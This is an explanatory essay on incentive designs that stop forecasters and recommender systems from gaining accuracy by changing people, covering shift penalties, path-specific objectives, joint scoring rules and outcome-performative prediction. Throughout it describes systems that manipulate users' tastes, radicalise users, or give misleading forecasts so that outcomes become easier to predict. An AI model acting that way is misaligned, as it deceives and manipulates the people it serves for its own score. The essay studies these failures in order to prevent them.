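If a platform finds that its recommender has gained accuracy by changing users, it could keep the recommender but give it an objective that still rewards it for anticipating people's reactions, and not for making people easier to predict. Under this objective, the drug agency would publish 70% instead of 85%, and the navigation service would publish about 60.8% instead of 58.75%, because 70% and 60.8% are the forecasts that come true. Any proposed objective should produce the accurate forecast in both examples, since people move towards the forecast in one and away from it in the other.

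### A penalty on the shift

The most direct remedy is to charge the agency for moving patients. Suppose it takes a recovery rate of 70% as its baseline and adds a penalty of w times the squared shift from that rate:

objective = expected squared error + w(p − 0.70)²

The recovery rate moves three tenths as far as the forecast does, so the penalty equals 0.09w(q − 0.70)². Adding this to the agency's error and setting the slope to zero gives

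q = 0.70 + 0.06 / (0.40 + 0.09w)

| Weight (w) | Published rate | True rate | Expected squared error, without the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.2010 |
| 1 | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.2013 |
| 5 | 77.1% | 72.1% | 0.2035 |
| 10 | 74.6% | 71.4% | 0.2053 |
| 50 | 71.2% | 70.4% | 0.2086 |
| 100 | 70.6% | 70.2% | 0.2093 |

As the weight on a squared penalty grows, the published figure falls towards 70% but never reaches it. Close to 70%, the penalty is tiny, while the gain from making outcomes more predictable is still proportional to the exaggeration. To keep the exaggeration below one percentage point, the agency needs a weight of more than 42. A penalty on the absolute size of the shift works better, because the agency publishes exactly 70% at any weight of 0.4 or more. With either penalty, the agency loses at most the 0.009 it gained by exaggerating.

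The penalty fails the traffic test. Suppose road A is quieter on 70% of evenings without a forecast, and the service is penalised for changing that figure. When w is 10, the service forecasts 48.4%, but A is then quieter on 64.5% of evenings. As w grows, the forecast approaches 30%, which misinforms drivers but doesn't change their behaviour.

A recommender is harder to penalise because nobody can observe people's tastes directly, or how those tastes would change under a system that hasn't been deployed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past recommendations and clicks, then use it to simulate how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. Their penalty depends on how much users would have liked the same items if their tastes had followed a "safe" course, rather than on the distance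 between old and new tastes.

The recommender's objective adds up how engaging its items are under users' actual tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The last two serve as the safe courses for users' tastes. If the recommender gives someone a passion for videos they would once have disliked, recommending those videos raises its score under their actual tastes but lowers it under the other two.

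Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, which gave a recommender a reason to push them there. These are the scores of two recommenders trained for long-term results:

| Items judged by | No penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' actual tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

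Without the penalty, the recommender kept users engaged with items they would earlier have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement would probably disagree.

Those figures assume that the designers know exactly how tastes change. When the researchers used their learned model of users instead, the penalty still worked and engagement fell by only 14%. But the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total score, putting it at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A firm could have relied on the model to identify the safer recommender, but not to measure how safe either one was.

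The method also penalises changes that people would welcome. Someone who comes to love opera through a recommender has moved away from their initial tastes, and perhaps also from the tastes that random recommendations would have given them. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution, because their list of safe changes is bound to be incomplete.

### Withholding credit for part of a person

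A designer can also stop a system from gaining reward by changing parts of a person that it shouldn't influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of a person delicate if it is hard to say what we want it to be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

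They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed calculates as if the short way would stay blocked even after a push, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the person's position but has no reason to cause them.

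The guarantee comes from a causal diagram in which the path-specific objective cuts the arrows leading into the delicate part. No path then runs from the agent's action through that part to its reward, so the agent has no incentive to control it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't intend to influence that part, in roughly Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense of intention.

In the cure-rate example, let the recovery rate be the delicate part, and let b be the rate under the default. The agency then minimises

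(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The agency's forecast can't affect b, so it publishes b. If the default is an honest forecast, b is 70% and the agency publishes 70%, with no weight to tune.

In the traffic example, though, b is 70% if the default is to publish nothing. The service then publishes 70%, as it would if it ignored its influence, because the objective removes the effect of drivers' reactions on its prediction error as well as on the uncertainty.

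The service could fix this by resetting the default to its own latest forecast after every round. This would amount to retraining, and the forecast would settle at 60.8%. But Farquhar and colleagues advise against letting the default depend on the system's current behaviour, because the usual proofs that learning converges no longer apply.

They tested their objective on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as the delicate part. Interests changed less than without protection, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Rotating recommenders between copies of the site slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

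Users' interests still changed considerably under the path-specific objective, because an accurate recommender keeps showing users their favourite topics, which strengthens those interests as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their approach is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They give a counterexample in which the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them. A recommender rewarded only for showing interesting content could then radicalise that user without any incentive to do so.

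Designers also have to decide what to protect. Farquhar and colleagues left users' loyalty unprotected because they think a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. But changes in loyalty were the usual reason the site in the original simulation ended up with only one type of user. The path-specific objective did little to slow those changes, so a recommender could still become more accurate by losing the users it predicted badly.

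### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes the reward for predictability by making forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals on the same outcome. With two agencies and squared error, the first one tries to minimise

(q₁ − p)² + p(1 − p) − (q₂ − p)² − p(1 − p)

The irreducible uncertainty, p(1 − p), cancels. If an agency makes patients more predictable, its rival benefits just as much.

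Suppose patients believe the average of the two published figures. Substituting their response for p makes the first agency's objective 0.7q₁² − 0.98q₁, plus terms it can't affect. This is lowest at q₁ = 0.70, whatever the other agency publishes. If the agencies shared an audience but each minimised only its own error, both would publish about 75.5%. In the traffic example, relative scoring leads both services to publish 60.8%. Relative scoring therefore passes both tests, and it doesn't need a weight or a baseline.

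Hudson designed the rule for a different situation, in which someone asks what would happen under each available action and then chooses one. A lone forecaster has an incentive to mislead that person. In an example adapted from Hudson, who takes it from Othman and Sandholm, a patient can choose between a treatment that cures 50% of people and one that cures 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the patient chooses the better treatment and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better treatment cures only 20%, the patient chooses the other, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never scored, because the patient doesn't take that treatment.

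Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this if there is one forecaster, the rule treats all outcomes alike, and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that relative scoring can prevent it with two or more forecasters. The decision-maker, here the patient, believes the most favourable forecast for each treatment. If one forecaster understates the best treatment's cure rate, a rival can win by giving the true rate, which leads the patient to choose that treatment. If one forecaster overstates a poor treatment's cure rate and the patient chooses it, a rival can win by giving the true rate. So in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the patient gets the best treatment and every forecast for it is honest.

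Hudson also proves that any rule that has this guarantee and treats all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike must be zero-sum, meaning the forecasters' scores always add up to a constant. Developers are therefore unlikely to get the guarantee by accident. But the guarantee covers only the chosen action. Unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random, forecasts for the other actions may be somewhat wrong, because nobody scores them.

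In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson compared relative scoring with ordinary training that took account of the forecast's effect on the decision. The model with ordinary training became more accurate about the actions it led the decision-maker to choose, but less accurate across all the actions. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving earlier and at a lower level. Models trained with relative scoring were somewhat less accurate about the chosen actions but avoided both problems. Relative scoring also removed most of the manipulation from a model that had already learned it.

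The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. When one knows more than another, it can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose forecasters A and B both know that one drug cures 50% of patients. A second drug cures 45%, but only A knows this, and B thinks it cures 20%. If both report what they believe, the patient takes the first drug and neither forecaster wins. If A claims that the second drug cures 51%, the patient takes that one instead. A wins because its forecast is off by 6 points and B's by 25, but the patient's chance of recovery falls from 50% to 45%. Hudson found no sign of dishonesty in a simulation that included forecasters that disagreed slightly, but these forecasters were versions of the same model and so knew much the same things.

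A vague list of actions also lets a forecaster influence the outcome. Hudson imagines a professor who asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order. A forecaster can say that he won't enjoy the meal, which may lead him to order something cheap, making the forecast come true. A more detailed list reduces the problem. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a long list by repeatedly halving it, so a million options would take about 20 comparisons.

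### Stating the wanted outcome

An institution can state how it wants to change people instead of hiding that wish inside an accuracy score. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) develops this approach for outcome performativity, where a prediction or decision affects a person's outcome but not their other characteristics. For instance, a school's offer of extra help may change a student's chance of graduating but not her past test scores.

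A school that cares about accuracy can use squared error, while one that cares about graduation can use a loss that doesn't depend on the prediction, such as 1 for each student who fails to graduate and 0 for each who succeeds. Kim and Perdomo want a single model to serve both schools. The model estimates each student's chance of graduating under each possible decision, and each school then picks the decision that is best by its own loss. They call such a model a performative omnipredictor.

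The drug agency can use the cure-rate formula to serve different objectives. It would choose 85% to get the lowest squared error, 100% to get the most recoveries, and 70% if it wanted only to be right.

For people as varied as students, the true formula may be very complicated. Kim and Perdomo prove that a much simpler model can still lead to decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen set, for every loss on a chosen list. The model must correctly estimate how well each rule would do on average, but it doesn't have to get each student's chance right. Their algorithm looks for a rule whose results the model predicts wrongly, corrects the model, and repeats.

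Suppose, for example, that tutoring helps half the students and harms the other half equally. A standard logistic regression that adds one effect for the type of student and another for tutoring would estimate both as zero and predict a 50% chance of success for everyone. The school couldn't use these predictions to decide whom to tutor. Kim and Perdomo's algorithm would detect that tutoring only the students it helps works better than the model predicts, and would correct the model.

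The algorithm needs data from a trial that assigns decisions at random. A school with too few tutors could reasonably allocate places by lottery, whereas an agency would have to publish random cure rates to patients. The framework also leaves out cases where people change their characteristics to get a better decision, or where the mix of people changes in response, as when moderate readers stop reading an inflammatory newspaper.

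Stating the desired outcome openly lets people see the aim and dispute it, but it doesn't limit the influence. An agency that aims for recoveries tells a bigger lie than one that aims for accuracy. An institution can more easily pursue such an aim honestly if it can do more than make predictions. A school can give a student a tutor without telling her anything false, but the drug agency can only publish a figure.

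### Who decides what is normal

*When Predictions Shape Reality* reports Khosrowi's observation that some people who write about performativity welcome it when its effects are good, while others try to counteract it. Khosrowi finds neither attitude satisfactory, because the first lets values undermine a model's credibility and the second may lose benefits. Penalties and path-specific objectives mostly reflect the second attitude, and both methods depend on a claim about how people would have been without the influence.

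Even for the cure rate, there are at least three reasonable baselines. Suppose that patients who hear no forecast expect a 50% chance of recovery, so 64% of them recover. This table shows what the agency would publish under each baseline, with the true rate in brackets:

| Baseline | Recovery rate at baseline | Squared penalty, w = 10 | Path-specific objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients hear no forecast | 64% | 60.8% (67.2%) | 64% (68.2%) |
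| Patients hear an honest forecast | 70% | 74.6% (71.4%) | 70% (70%) |
| Patients today, after years of hearing 85% | 74.5% | 85% (74.5%) | 74.5% (71.4%) |

If the baseline is silence, both objectives lead the agency to understate the cure rate, and patients who believe the published figure may turn down a drug that would help them. If the baseline is the present, the shift is zero at 85%, so the agency keeps publishing that exaggerated figure however large w is. Only the path-specific objective with an honest baseline gives exactly the right answer, but an agency that can calculate that baseline already knows what to publish.

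It isn't clear what would count as a neutral baseline for a recommender. Someone's tastes when they join a site may already reflect years of using another one. Random recommendations may not be neutral either, because their effect on people depends on what is in the catalogue. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is how a person's tastes would develop if they could see and weigh up everything on offer. Nobody can observe that, so they use random recommendations instead. Farquhar and colleagues prefer a default taken from a trustworthy system, which requires someone to decide which system to trust.

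The designer also has to choose what to compare with the baseline. When the lender minimises performative risk, stronger applicants repay more often and weaker ones less often, by equal amounts. If the two groups are the same size, a penalty on the average shift would be zero even though the groups moved further apart. Tsoy and colleagues say they know of only one other study of effects beyond accuracy when a forecaster minimises performative risk, by Jin and colleagues (2024), on polarisation and fairness.

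Choosing a baseline is a value judgement. Farquhar and colleagues want to spare designers from ranking people's preferences, and point out that it may be wrong for a system to rank them at all. But a designer who treats a user's tastes at 15 as the baseline ranks them above the tastes the user would have developed by 20. A parent, the user and the company might each choose a different baseline.

Hudson's rule avoids the baseline but leaves the decision-maker to judge which outcome is better. Suppose a newspaper editor privately asks two equally well-informed forecasters how likely a bank run would be if she published each possible forecast. They tell her that a forecast of 40% would be accurate, and so would one of 95%. Neither forecaster gains if she publishes 95%, even though that would make the outcome easier to predict. If she publishes 40% because she wants the bank to survive, she has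 still used a forecast to influence people, but she has told them the truth and can explain her choice.
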